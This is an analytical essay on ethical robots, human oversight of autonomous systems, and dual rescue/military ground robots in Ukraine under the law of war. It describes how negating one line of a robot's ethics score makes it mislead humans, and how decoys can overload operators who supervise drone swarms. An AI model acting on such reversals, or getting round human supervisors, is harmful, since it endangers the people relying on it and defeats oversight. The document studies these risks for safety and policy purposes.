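The software then scored each predicted outcome by distance from the wrong button. If d is the distance in metres at which one of the robots ends up, its score is

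q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (d − 0.25))).

This is a sigmoid, a curve that rises from near 0 to near 1. A human who ends up at the wrong button has d = 0 and scores 1/(1 + e^2.5), or 0.076. At 25 centimetres the score is 0.5, and at 1 metre it is already 0.9994. The software calculates one score for the human and another for the assistant, and a single line determines how they count:

- Helpful robot: q = q_human
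- Selfish robot: q = q_robot
- Harmful robot: q = −q_human

The assistant then takes the action with the highest q, provided that the best and worst actions differ by more than 0.2. If the correct button is well away from the wrong one, the most important options score as follows:

| The human is heading for | The assistant's action | The human ends up at | Helpful score | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
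| The wrong button | Do nothing | The wrong button | 0.076 | −0.076 |
| The wrong button | Point to the correct button | The correct button | Nearly 1 | Nearly −1 |
| The correct button | Do nothing | The correct button | Nearly 1 | Nearly −1 |
| The correct button | Point to the wrong button | The wrong button | 0.076 | −0.076 |

A helpful assistant corrects a human who is going wrong and otherwise leaves them alone. If a minus sign reverses its rule, the assistant misleads a human who is going right and otherwise leaves them alone. The real robots behaved this way in the trials. The harmful robot never went to the correct button itself because it gained nothing by winning.

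The selfish robot ignored the human and walked to the correct button. It did so to get farther from the wrong button, because its score measures that distance and gives no credit for reaching the correct one. A robot that started a metre from the wrong button would score 0.9994 by standing still and could gain less than 0.001 by walking, but in this arena that was enough to make it walk. In a more complicated arena, a score like this could produce behaviour nobody wanted, even without tampering.

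### Is a reversed rescue robot a weapon?

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that building an ethical robot also makes it easier to build an unethical one, because people can always exploit the AI that ethical behaviour requires. A robot like theirs uses q to rank its possible actions from best to worst for a person. Replacing q with −q reverses that ranking, so the action that was worst for the person comes first.

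Ethical rules that a system learns can be reversed as easily as handwritten scores. GenEth, a system that Dennis and Fisher describe, learns from professional ethicists' judgements about particular cases. It compares two actions on several ethical features and works out which one is preferable. Reprogramming the robot to take the other action would reverse the system's effect, however carefully the ethicists had taught it.

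But a reversed robot can do no worse than the worst option on its list. The shell-game assistant could mislead the human because its options included pointing to either button. If Vanderelst and Winfield had let it point only to the correct one, the harmful version could have withheld help but not given false directions. The hole robot would be more dangerous, because the manoeuvre it uses to make people swerve away from the hole could also send them towards it.

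The harm also depends on whether the person trusts the robot. The "human" in the experiment was a robot that always followed a hint. Real people would probably stop listening after losing a few rounds, though someone trapped in a smoke-filled building might get only one piece of advice.

Reversing the score that a search drone is built to maximize would not turn it into an attack drone. If the score rises with the number of survivors found, the reversed drone would avoid finding anyone, or perhaps report occupied buildings as empty. People could die as a result, but the drone would be useless to an attacker, who wants it to find people as well as it can. The attacker would keep the search score, change what happens after a detection, and add a weapon. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about sabotage and deception than about converting rescue robots for war.

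Vanderelst and Winfield make a broader argument that does apply to conversion. A robot needs to understand people's weaknesses, preferences and emotions to help them well, and the better it understands them, the more an unscrupulous manufacturer can do with that understanding. The argument depends on the understanding being useful for both purposes, not on a neat reversal. Knowing how to calm a frightened casualty could also help a robot manipulate one, but knowing how to splint a leg would be of little value to an attacker.

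If a module only blocks actions, removing it doesn't give the robot a harmful goal or a weapon. An unarmed rescue drone without such a module may fly too close to a helicopter. Removing Arkin's governor is much more dangerous, because the drone already had missiles and a controller that proposes attacks before anyone added the governor.

Arkin's governor can veto actions, but its proportionality step also predicts how much harm each option would do and selects the least harmful, so that step has the same weakness as the Bristol robot. A malicious programmer could make it select the most harmful option instead, but would also have to disable the prohibitions and the limit on civilian harm. The programmer could also exploit the evidence module, since software that recognises hospitals in order to spare them could help someone find hospitals to attack.

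The Parkinson's governor is harder to reverse because it has no overall score to negate. Someone who wanted it to upset patients would have to replace its remarks one by one. They could still use the evidence module, which detects when a patient is angry or withdrawn.

### Who can change the line?

Winfield returned to the experiment in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a collection of replies to critics of machine ethics. He warns that people could trick an ethical robot into misbehaving or, more seriously, that someone could hack its code, accidentally or maliciously. Any robot has this problem, but he considers ethical robots unusually vulnerable because their rules occupy a few lines of code, "a single point of vulnerability", and changing those lines could have severe consequences.

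A related robot by Vanderelst and Winfield followed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Nallur notes that a typo could completely reverse its priorities and still be valid code. Such an accidental reversal is the easiest kind to guard against, because an engineer who had the shell-game robot play one round with a human going the wrong way would notice at once that it wasn't helping.

Keeping the rules in one place also makes them easier to check. Dennis and colleagues could verify the consequence engine partly because they had separated it from the rest of the robot. If the designers had scattered the same rules through thousands of lines of code, both attackers and inspectors would have had more trouble finding them. For a rescue robot, a small, well-guarded module seems better, because rescuers gain more from a thorough check than from hiding the rules.

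Designers have suggested ways to protect a robot's ethical rules from being changed. Arkin's design requires "two-key permission" for any change to the rules that encode the laws of war, so presumably no one could alter them alone. Vanderelst and Winfield consider a robot that must confirm its rules with a secure server and shuts down if the check fails. They think this is feasible but unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker.

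These safeguards would protect a fire service better than they would protect the public from an army. The fire service wants its robot to stay helpful, and the likely threats are outsiders and mistakes. An army that wanted looser rules could change them itself, because it would hold both keys and run the server. Relying on a server could also be a weakness in either setting, because a collapsed building or an enemy jammer can cut the connection, and a robot that shuts down whenever it loses contact can't continue a rescue.

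Winfield and his co-authors in Poulsen and colleagues differ in how much they worry about misuse. The philosopher Erica Neely points out that almost anything can be misused. A heavy object can kill someone if it falls from a window, but nobody concludes that all objects should be light. Adam Poulsen, who works on care robots, doesn't think possible misuse is a good reason to stop the research. Winfield doesn't call for an end to it either, but he doubts that using ethical robots in the real world is wise. If they ever become practical, he wants them to be tested more strictly and to have more regulatory oversight than other robots.

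Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that preventing unethical robots is beyond the scope of engineering and requires regulation and legislation. They argue that robots are tools, so people must always be responsible for what robots do. When they wrote, several groups had proposed codes of conduct for robotics. None of these codes was binding, but existing law on weapons and product liability already applied to robots.

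Their experiment shows that a robot's good behaviour does not stop whoever controls its code from making it behave badly, but it doesn't show that a law would. A hacker who breaks into a robot will probably ignore the law too. Law has more influence over manufacturers, because they can be identified and found, and they have products to sell.

If such a law required new approval only after large software changes, it would not cover a reversal that altered one line. The Pentagon's rule on changed targets avoids this problem because it can apply however little of the code has changed. A rule for civilian robots could likewise require new approval whenever someone changes whose interests the robot serves.

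## Does human oversight designed for rescue work for weapons?

Whoever controls a robot's software can remove its ethical rules, so fire services and armies also rely on people to supervise their robots. Several groups of researchers have tested how well people supervise machines that make life-and-death decisions, mostly using simulated medical triage, in which someone decides which patients get scarce treatment first. The results are more likely to apply to weapons if they reflect how people behave in general rather than something specific to medicine.

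### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

Besides approving each action or watching with a veto, a person can supervise a robot by setting limits in advance and leaving it to act within them. The three forms differ most in what happens when the person does nothing:

| Form | If the person does nothing | What it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The robot waits | Enough time for every decision |
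| Veto | The robot goes ahead | A clear view of what the robot is about to do, and a working link |
| Limits in advance | The robot acts within the limits | Foresight, and limits the robot can follow |

Approval takes the most time. Suppose one operator supervises 30 drones, each drone proposes an action every five minutes, and a proper check takes 20 seconds. Six proposals arrive every minute and need two minutes of checking, so the operator has to let a queue build up or approve half of them unchecked. If the drones passed on only the quarter that raised moral questions, the checks would take 30 seconds per minute, but the operator would then depend on the drones to identify those questions.

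Limits set in advance avoid the queue, but whoever sets them has to predict what will happen. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues point out that someone who decides beforehand has time to think but doesn't know exactly what will happen, while someone who decides on the spot knows more but may have no time. The researchers, who work at the Dutch defence research institute TNO, suggest making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and keeping real-time control for late adjustments.

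It can be hard to tell whether a robot is still carrying out a decision that people made earlier. A guided torpedo clearly is, but Van Diggelen and colleagues are less sure about a naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain ship, or an unmanned boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. The more room a robot has to interpret its orders, the less the person who gave them has decided. A rescue swarm would raise the same difficulty if it were ordered to help "the most vulnerable" first rather than search a particular street.

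In every form of supervision, the human also needs information, competence and the authority to refuse. People who lack these may still get the blame when something goes wrong. Researchers call such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. Longo adds that operators can keep their formal responsibility while losing any practical way to object, for example when oversight is reduced to a prompt they must confirm.

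The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for meaningful human control. The system must respond to people's moral reasons and to the relevant facts ("tracking"), and at least one person must understand the system and accept responsibility for it ("tracing"). Neither condition requires someone to watch every action. A swarm that keeps mapping roofs after the incident commander has learned of a flooded school fails the tracking condition. If nobody on the crew or at the manufacturer understands the swarm well enough to take responsibility for that, it also fails the tracing condition.

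Both conditions apply equally well to weapons, although they don't settle which reasons a weapon should respond to. The idea of meaningful human control came out of the debate over autonomous weapons, where diplomats still argue about it, and TNO later tried to measure it in a simulated hospital.

### The triage experiments at TNO

For *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021), van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues asked seven health professionals to sort simulated patients in a pandemic. Each patient could go to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients who waited got sicker. The participants sorted 16 patients alone and then 16 more under each of three arrangements:

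- Advice: a software agent recommended a level of care and estimated the patient's chances, and the participant decided.
- Shared work: the agent kept the straightforward patients and passed on the moral dilemmas, such as two patients who both needed the last intensive-care bed. The participant could change this division.
- Autonomy: the agent sorted everyone while the participant watched, with no way to overrule it.

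For shared work and autonomy, the participants first filled in a questionnaire about their values. The agent gave patients 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average and 1 for mild. It added or subtracted 0.25 for each of four personal characteristics (age, profession, gender and family situation) that the participant thought should count. Patients with at least 2.5 points qualified for intensive care, and those with at least 1.5 for a ward. A participant's values could therefore change where a patient went. For example, if a severely ill patient lost points on three characteristics and the participant had no preference on the fourth, the patient scored 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 and went to a ward instead of intensive care.

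Most participants ranked advice first because it left every decision to them. Six of the seven liked autonomy least, and the seventh accepted it only if people could overrule the agent. None of them felt in control with the questionnaire, even when they thought the agent was following their answers. They felt responsible for their own decisions but not for the agent's, which is a serious problem if the supervisor is meant to be accountable for the machine.

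Many participants changed their minds when the agent's advice differed from their own judgment, and one explained that "all those other doctors probably know best". But the advice came from ten non-experts whom the researchers had asked to sort the same patients. The agents also gave explanations, partly to keep people from trusting them too much, but the participants felt too rushed to read much of them. One said that reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients.

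Seven people are too few to show which arrangement works best, especially since they all tried the arrangements in the same order. TNO therefore ran a larger experiment in February 2021, in which 21 people from outside medicine tried the three arrangements in random order. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) compared the decisions with those of an experienced ambulance nurse, who had marked which options fitted the ethical guidelines for each patient.

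Only 54% of the decisions complied with the guidelines. Compliance was highest when the participant and the agent divided the patients, and second highest when the agent gave advice. With the autonomous agent, compliance was not significantly higher than when participants worked alone. More simulated patients also survived with advice or divided work than with autonomy. Yet participants reported about the same control in every round. The health professionals in the first study had noticed a difference, so the feeling of control isn't always wrong, but it seems a poor test of whether supervision is working.

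The 54% figure probably makes the participants look worse than they were. The nurse judged each patient without knowing how many beds were left, but a participant might break the guidelines for one patient to save a bed for someone sicker. Van den Bosch and colleagues think some participants did this, although the experiment couldn't confirm it.

The researchers also checked whether participants' decisions matched the values they had stated in the questionnaire, and found no relationship, even when participants worked alone. Van den Bosch and colleagues mainly blame the questionnaire, which asked about age or marital status in the abstract instead of giving people a situation in which they had to choose. The result should concern anyone who relies on limits set in advance, such as an army's rules of engagement. Lawyers and commanders put much more thought into those rules than these participants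 put into a questionnaire, but they also have to write them for situations they can only imagine.

Two other experiments broadly agree with TNO's. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, 72 people worked with artificial agents in simulated firefighting. They agreed with the agent more, had more moral trust in it and had more control over it when it was less autonomous. *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, a thesis from Radboud University, studied pandemic triage with an agent that was sometimes biased. Participants who received its advice without explanations didn't correct for the bias. Leaving the decision to a person helps, but it doesn't protect patients from bad advice.

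### What makes medics hand over a decision

While TNO studied how people can keep control of a machine, DARPA's In the Moment programme studies what would make them willing to hand decisions over to one. DARPA (2022) launched the programme with military operations in mind, for difficult situations in which experts don't agree on a right answer. Without agreed answers to test an algorithm against, engineers compare it with trusted human decision-makers.

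DARPA (2023) planned to start with triage in small military units and then move on to mass casualties. The second phase began in April 2025 and also covered cybersecurity, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*.

The researchers describe a decision-maker by a set of attributes. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) introduces 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert", the tendency to favour patients who seem to deserve help more. In Kitware's later system, a language model rates how strongly each option reflects an attribute, and a short calculation picks the option whose rating is closest to a target value.

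Suppose a thief and the person who tried to stop the theft are both injured, the thief more seriously. If treating the thief first rates 0.1 for moral desert and treating the other person first rates 0.9, a target of 0.2 selects the thief and a target of 0.8 selects the other person. These numbers are made up, but *ALIGN* (2025) shows a similar switch in a related system. It normally chose to treat the thief first because of the injuries, but chose the other person when the researchers set it to high moral desert. As with the shell-game robot's minus sign, a small change of setting decides who gets help, although here the designers want users to be able to change it.

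The programme's evaluation team tested such aids on 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues measured how strongly each participant favoured patients who weren't to blame for the situation, patients from their own unit, their own safety, and searching for more casualties over staying with the current one. The more closely an aid's decisions matched a participant's, the more the participant trusted it. When participants had to delegate to either an aligned aid or an unaligned one, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time, meeting the programme's second-phase target.

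The 85% doesn't show that medics would delegate at all, because deciding for themselves wasn't one of the choices. Alignment and trust were also only weakly correlated (0.22 in one test and 0.23 in another), so alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust.

A trusted aid may also be wrong. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons justify treating one wounded soldier before another. An aid that copied a medic's preference for their own unit could win that medic's trust and still give advice that breaks the law. TNO's participants were already too ready to accept advice from strangers, and people may be even less likely to check an aid that shares their preferences. This matters more in the programme's second phase, which Kitware says aims for "human-off-the-loop" delegation.

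### From patients to targets

The findings most likely to apply to weapons are about people under pressure, who accept advice too readily, skip explanations, and feel little responsibility for decisions they only watched. These tendencies don't depend on medicine. But how much people rely on software varies by task. The Australian cadets who played gunners made similar decisions whether the labels on their screens were right, wrong or missing.

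The findings about which arrangement works best are less likely to apply to weapons, because waiting for an operator's approval usually does less harm with a weapon than in triage. A veto is also more dangerous with a weapon, because the attack goes ahead if the operator looks away.

Defence is the main exception. If a missile is approaching a ship, holding fire may kill the crew. Van der Waa and colleagues give missile defence as an example of a task that happens too fast for people to make the decisions. They put underground search and rescue in the same group because the robot may lose contact with its operator. For these tasks, both rescuers and soldiers have to rely mostly on limits set in advance, and TNO's participants felt this kind of control least.

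Many triage decisions are also easier to correct than an attack, which nobody can reverse after impact. A doctor can move a patient from a ward to intensive care when a bed becomes free, as long as the patient is still alive. The autonomous arrangement at TNO relied on people to watch the agent, notice its mistakes and give it better instructions for the next round. With a weapon, people may die before anyone learns that the instructions were bad.

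Casualties often can't consent to triage, and some will lose out to other patients. But someone who didn't know whether they would be hurt could reasonably agree to a fair triage system, because it would improve their chances. A person an army means to attack has no such reason to agree to its targeting system, and neither do most civilians nearby. Longo wants people to be able to challenge how a triage system classifies them. A target can sometimes surrender but can't appeal, so a weapon's supervisor is often the only person able to object on the target's behalf.

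An enemy also makes supervision harder. Van Diggelen and colleagues mention fighters who use human shields or hide in hospitals, and propaganda that uses manipulated videos to accuse soldiers of immoral behaviour. An enemy can also overload the operator with decoys. If decoys doubled the number of proposals from the 30 drones, the operator would have time to check only a quarter of them.

Soldiers in war can have a wider choice than TNO's participants had. In an example van Diggelen and colleagues take from Afghanistan, Taliban fighters shoot at American soldiers from the roof of an apartment building that may have families inside. The soldiers can call in artillery, approach and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw. Each option divides the danger differently between soldiers and civilians. TNO's participants had to give every patient some level of care and could not reject the whole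 task as a mistake.

An army that wanted to know whether its supervisors have control would therefore need its own experiments. It could borrow TNO's practice of checking people's decisions as well as asking them how they feel. But it would need gunners instead of doctors, an opponent who tries to mislead them, and a count of the attacks they should have refused. Van den Bosch and colleagues say that nobody can simply reuse their triage questions for another task.

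### One swarm for soldiers and firefighters

STEADFAST's drone swarms are meant for both soldiers and first responders, so habits of supervision may pass between rescue and war even if no experiment supports the transfer. Longo's literature review for the project describes several ways this could happen.

The operator of a swarm sees the scene through heat signatures, icons and scores, which can hide how limited the swarm's information is. Longo cites a trial in which software estimated people's heart rates from drone video with an average error of 14.3 beats per minute and failed on a third of the recordings. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone affected the results. If the screen turns such an estimate into a triage category with a single confidence score, the operator can't see those problems. The log then records only that the operator approved the category, so the operator gets the blame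 if the category was wrong. A targeting screen could hide doubts about a person's status in the same way.

One existing triage method for drones handles doubt better. It puts some people in a separate "violet" category because nobody can ethically declare a person dead from a distance. A targeting screen could similarly mark people whose status is unclear and leave them out of the targets it offers.

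The labels on a screen can also change meaning when the users change. Longo warns that a system for finding vulnerable people could later help someone pick out "suspicious" people or easy targets, and that flood-mapping software could end up being used for border surveillance. Longo therefore asks developers whether the same software is meant to locate both "victims" and "enemy forces", and how they keep the two apart. Developers should also know who defines labels such as "helper" and "adversary".

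Routines can also carry over from rescue to war. Longo argues that the way a screen presents alerts gradually becomes fixed in procedures and training. A rescue crew should learn to act on weak evidence, since even a 1% chance of a survivor can justify a search. The same habit would be disastrous in soldiers who used a similar screen to approve attacks.

A feature that makes sense in rescue may even help an enemy when used on a weapon. TNO's researchers want software to detect when its human partner is overloaded and adapt, and STEADFAST is exploring swarms that take over more of the work when physiological signals suggest that the operator is struggling. Longo objects that operators may not know why the swarm has taken over and may lose their skill at difficult judgements, and that employers may use the data to assess them. If the swarm were armed, an enemy could also overwhelm the operator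 with decoys, causing the swarm to act more independently just when it was detecting the most false targets.

Longo proposes building limits into the data, the access rights and the screens, and recording where each capability goes. Longo also supports "ethical hard stops", which would prevent a casualty-triage system from quietly becoming a surveillance or targeting system. For a fire service's swarm, developers could leave out any "hostile" label, delete images of survivors after the rescue, and block the export of people's locations to other systems. They would have to do this early, because a shared database or label is much harder to remove once several organisations depend on it.

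Such limits would work best against gradual drift, like a police force asking for flood footage because it exists. They would do less to stop an army that has the source code and wants to change it. They are also harder to write for STEADFAST than for a purely civilian project, because a ban on military use would rule out searching for wounded soldiers. The limits have to separate that search from the search for people to attack. Longo lists how to secure such limits as an open research question.

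## What happens when one robot does both jobs?

The Ukrainian army already uses the same models of ground robot, and sometimes the same machine, to evacuate wounded soldiers and to carry ammunition or guns. The law of war protects ambulances but not supply vehicles, so a robot's legal status can change several times in a day.

### Ammunition in, wounded out

On 25 April 2026, a robot reached a 77-year-old woman who was walking out of contested ground near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine. It carried a blanket on which an operator had painted "Grandma, get on!" The Ukrainian army's Cerberus unit had sent the robot because Russian drones made an ordinary evacuation impossible. Cerberus also uses robots to move ammunition and wounded soldiers on the same part of the front. According to Military Times (2026), Ukrainian units sometimes do all three jobs within a week, and sometimes with one machine.

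One trip can combine both jobs. ArmyInform's *One for three* (2025) describes an operation of more than ten hours in which a TerMIT, a robot from the Ukrainian company Tencore, delivered equipment to the edge of the combat area. It then brought out two wounded soldiers and went back for a third. Khomenko and Frolova report another case in *Ukrainian “Zmiy-500” Ground Drone Rescues Wounded Soldier After 21-Mile War Zone Mission*. A robot took food, fuel and water to an infantry position, and the soldiers unloaded it to make room for a man with a severe leg injury.

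The TerMIT can also carry a grenade launcher or a machine gun. Tencore has delivered more than 4,000 ground robots to the army. Its co-founder told Rozouvan (2026) that very few of them are used in combat, but that the army sometimes fits its own weapon mounts, which the company discovers from videos (*Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*). In March 2026, Tencore added a module for laying mines (Kohanets, *Ukraine’s TerMIT Ground Drone Adapts to TM-62 Mines With New Mine-Laying Module*).

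Another manufacturer, DevDroid, sells separate models for the two jobs. Its Maul is a wheeled, armoured capsule that carries one casualty. Soldier's *Robot rescue* describes a six-hour rescue in which a mine blew off one of the Maul's wheels, but the operators could still drive it. DevDroid's armed Droid TW 12.7 defended a road junction for 45 days in the summer of 2025, according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). The robot's operator fired its machine gun from about 10 kilometres away.

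Ukraine's ground robots carried out 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to defence ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Most of the missions were supply runs or evacuations, and supply seems to be far more common. Kohanets reports in *Ukraine Third Army Corps Deploys Ground Robots to Evacuate 600 Wounded Soldiers* that one army corps used its robots for both jobs. In its first year it ran more than 18,000 robot missions, moved 4,500 tons of cargo and evacuated more than 600 wounded. That is about one casualty for every 30 missions, so a Russian drone pilot who guesses that an unmarked robot is carrying no casualty will usually be right.

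### What makes a vehicle an ambulance

Under Article 8(g) of Additional Protocol I, any military or civilian vehicle counts as a medical transport if a party to the conflict assigns it exclusively to medical transportation and a competent authority of that party controls it (quoted in Jourdan, 2026, *When loss of protection does not permit attack*).

Chatham House (2026), a London policy institute, explains in a report on wartime medical care that an "exclusively" medical assignment can be temporary. While it lasts, the vehicle may carry only the wounded and sick, medical staff, and medical equipment or supplies. A supply robot could therefore become an ambulance for the journey back, provided that soldiers emptied it first and someone with the authority reassigned it.

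The authority has to keep control throughout the operation so that nobody misuses the vehicle. For an army's own ambulances, the authority is the relevant branch of the armed forces. The requirement is more about who is responsible for the vehicle than who steers it, so a self-driving robot could probably meet it. Ukraine's 1st Separate Medical Battalion, which ran six robot evacuations in one day in April 2026, is a more obvious candidate for the role than a unit like Cerberus, which has to keep the infantry supplied.

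A medical transport may display the red cross, red crescent or red crystal. The emblem helps an enemy recognise the vehicle, but Chatham House stresses that it doesn't itself confer protection. An ammunition robot painted with a red cross still wouldn't be a medical transport. Using the emblem to get close enough to kill someone would be perfidy, a violation of the law of war.

An enemy may stop and search a medical transport but may not attack it. The transport can lose this special protection if its users commit "acts harmful to the enemy" outside its humanitarian work, such as moving ammunition or able-bodied fighters. The protection ends only after the enemy has given a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the users have ignored it. Chatham House says that if an ambulance is carrying both weapons and wounded people but poses no immediate threat, the enemy should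 let it finish its journey.

Losing special protection doesn't by itself make the vehicle a lawful target. Jourdan argues that an attacker must also show that it is a military objective, meaning that it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. If it doesn't meet both conditions, the enemy may seize it but not destroy it. The wounded on board keep their own protection throughout.

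These safeguards do little for a robot that was never assigned exclusively to medical work, because it has no special protection to lose. An army's supply robot is normally a lawful target, and the enemy doesn't have to warn its operator before attacking. If soldiers put a casualty on top of the remaining ammunition, the law protects the casualty but not the robot.

### Recognising a robot that changes role

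An enemy who wanted to obey these rules would find it difficult. A TerMIT looks much the same from the air whether it is carrying shells in or a casualty out, and its operators would have to put the emblem on or take it off each time its role changed. A painted cross also may not stand out to an infrared sensor, as Devitt and colleagues warned about protective symbols generally.

Ukrainian crews also have good reasons not to be recognised. In Euromaidan Press' *Four ground robots for one evacuation*, Maksym Shtrul, who commands a company in the medical battalion, says Russian forces try to hit anything that moves. A single evacuation robot once came under attack from about 15 drones as well as artillery. Shtrul doesn't think the Russians systematically hunt ground robots, but he values the robots partly because they give off little heat and fit under trees. An emblem protects a vehicle only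 if the enemy sees and respects it. A crew that expects to be shot at anyway will prefer camouflage, but then even a law-abiding enemy has no reason to hold fire, because it can't tell that the vehicle is an ambulance.

The robot's cameras add a problem that older ambulances had to a much smaller degree. Gathering military information and passing it to one side is an act harmful to the enemy. A remote operator needs video to drive, and that alone should be harmless, but the same video may show Russian positions. If the operator's unit forwards the video to the artillery, it is using the robot for reconnaissance while a patient is on board.

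Warnings are also harder to deliver to a robot. When an ambulance poses an immediate threat, the enemy is supposed to warn its staff. A robot has no staff inside, so the enemy would need a radio channel to the operator, or the robot would need a microphone and someone listening. Chatham House found it extremely difficult to identify any warnings in recent conflicts, even for hospitals, so drone pilots seem unlikely to warn robots.

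### Should an evacuation robot carry a gun?

Human medics may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients without losing their legal protection. Retter (2024), in *Should military robots designed to evacuate injured soldiers from the battlefield*, argues for arming evacuation robots on the same grounds. One objection is that the rule exists because medics can't be asked to sacrifice themselves when attacked unlawfully, whereas a robot has no life to lose. Retter accepts that a robot has no interest in its own survival, but a wrecked robot can't collect the next casualty, and the patient it is carrying has a life to defend. The First Geneva Convention also requires armies to protect the wounded from others, not just to refrain from attacking them.

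Retter assumes that the robot would decide for itself when to shoot. It would then be an autonomous weapon as well as an ambulance, and would have to make unusually fine distinctions. Medics may use force only against unlawful violence. They may not shoot to avoid capture or to stop the enemy from checking that their work is medical, and they must defend an enemy patient against their own side. The robot may shoot a soldier who walks up with a rifle intending to kill the patient, but not one who intends to take the patient prisoner or inspect what the robot is carrying.

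Retter therefore argues that the robot should be highly certain that an attack is unlawful, try communication and non-lethal means first, and use lethal force only as a last resort. The threshold rule for search and attack drones gives an idea of how certain it should be. Suppose that if the robot fails to stop a real attack, one person dies, the patient. If it shoots by mistake, it kills one soldier and also leads the enemy to fire on later evacuations, which kills four more people. The robot should then shoot only if the chance of an unlawful attack is above 5/(5 + 1), or about 83%. If the enemy already ignores the legal protection of evacuations, a mistaken shooting doesn't cause those four extra deaths, and the threshold falls to 50%. These numbers are made up, but they show that the case for arming robots is stronger when the law is less respected.

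In Ukraine, most attacks come from drones and artillery. A gun can't stop a shell, but it might stop a drone, and shooting down a drone by mistake kills nobody unless the bullets or debris hit someone. That makes a small anti-drone gun easier to justify than a weapon for use against people. But the treaty exception concerns weapons that medical personnel carry, and it isn't clear that it would cover a gun bolted to a vehicle. A pilot several hundred metres up might also mistake the armed ambulance for a Droid.

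Arming the robot also doesn't settle its legal status. Retter's argument depends on the attack being unlawful, and an attack on an unmarked robot that carries supplies all day may be lawful. An army would have to give its robots a proper medical assignment before it could claim a medic's right to defend them.

### Warships that search for survivors

In *Naval robots and rescue*, Sparrow, McLaughlin and Howard (2017) propose the opposite, giving armed robots some ability to rescue. Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention requires the parties, after each engagement at sea, to take "all possible measures" to search for and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick. A crewed warship can nearly always do something to help. But if the only vessels close enough to save anyone are unmanned, and nobody designed them to help, there may be no possible measures to take, and a navy could comply with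 the rule while leaving everyone in the water.

The main argument against the proposal is that unmanned boats are like torpedoes and mines, which nobody expects to look for survivors. Sparrow and colleagues accept that their idea seems implausible for anything that resembles a torpedo, but they think the analogy weakens as missions become more complex. The US Navy's Sea Hunter, for example, is a 40-metre unmanned vessel designed to spend more than a month at sea. It has much more in common with a patrol ship, which has a duty to help, than with a torpedo.

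The burden of helping with rescues is a serious objection for some vessels. Rescue equipment takes up space that could hold fuel or weapons, and a boat that stops to help is easy to hit. But Sparrow and colleagues ask only that unmanned vessels make "some contribution", which might mean reporting a position or dropping a life raft. A raft would be a small burden on a vessel the size of Sea Hunter. An unmanned submarine would have more difficulty, because any signal it sends can reveal where it is. It could perhaps release a buoy that transmits after the submarine has left.

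An enemy could also abuse the rescue function. A false distress call might lure an unmanned boat into an ambush, and people pretending to be shipwrecked might board it and steal its weapons or codes. A human crew could look at the lifeboat and judge whether the people in it were really in trouble. The unmanned boat would be less exposed if it dropped its raft from a distance and never took anyone aboard, but survivors too weak to climb into a raft would get little help.

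Sensors that find swimmers could help a navy rescue or attack them. But the legal judgement is simpler at sea than on land, because people in the water after a sinking are nearly always shipwrecked, and the law protects them as long as they don't fight. A navy could therefore prohibit firing the boat's weapons at anyone in the water, with few exceptions.

The naval proposal also avoids the Ukrainian robots' main legal difficulty. An armed boat that drops a life raft isn't presented as an ambulance, so it doesn't have to be assigned exclusively to medical work, and the enemy may still attack it. Combining the two jobs causes much more trouble for a robot that needs an ambulance's legal protection.

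### Approving a configuration and a mission

A certificate for "the TerMIT" would say little about whether a particular TerMIT was safe to use on a particular afternoon. Safety cases already depend on stated operating conditions, and for these robots the conditions would have to include what is on board and what the trip is for:

| Configuration and mission | Likely legal position | What someone would have to show |
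|---|---|---|
| Supplies for infantry | Military vehicle and normally a lawful target | The robot stays stable and controllable with the load |
| Casualty only, with a medical assignment | Medical transport | The ride is smooth enough, a lost link doesn't strand the patient, and nothing military is on board |
| Casualty and ammunition together | No special protection for the robot, though the casualty remains protected | Why the crew couldn't unload it first |
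| Machine gun | Weapon | The operator can identify targets, and the gun doesn't fire unintentionally |

Evidence about motors and steering would count in every row, but reliability depends heavily on the mission. A company commander quoted in The Strategist's *Ground robots are transforming battle-casualty evacuation in Ukraine* had lost two robots in 60 missions. A Ukrainian officer cited by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, said that in some conditions robots fail to arrive four times out of five. Failure matters more in an evacuation than in a supply run, because it can leave a wounded person lying in the open instead of wasting a load of water. Partly for this reason, a member of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade calls evacuation by robot a last resort in Militarnyi's *Ground Robotic System of Ukraine’s 13th Khartiia Brigade Saves Wounded Infantryman*.

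Autonomy narrows the approval further. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, reports that in November 2026 a Ukrainian robot covered almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering, on a route that troops had scanned beforehand. The success is evidence for that route in the condition it was in then, which can change. Shtrul describes glide bombs leaving craters about five metres deep in the roads his robots use.

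Someone would also have to verify each change of role. Before a supply robot took a casualty, a soldier would need to remove the ammunition and any weapon, make sure the video went only to the people running the evacuation, and record the new assignment with the responsible authority. Any emblem would have to come off before the robot went back to supply work. The manufacturer, Tencore, can't do these checks because it doesn't always know which of its robots have guns. Its safety file would be out of date as soon as a workshop near the front fitted a different mount.

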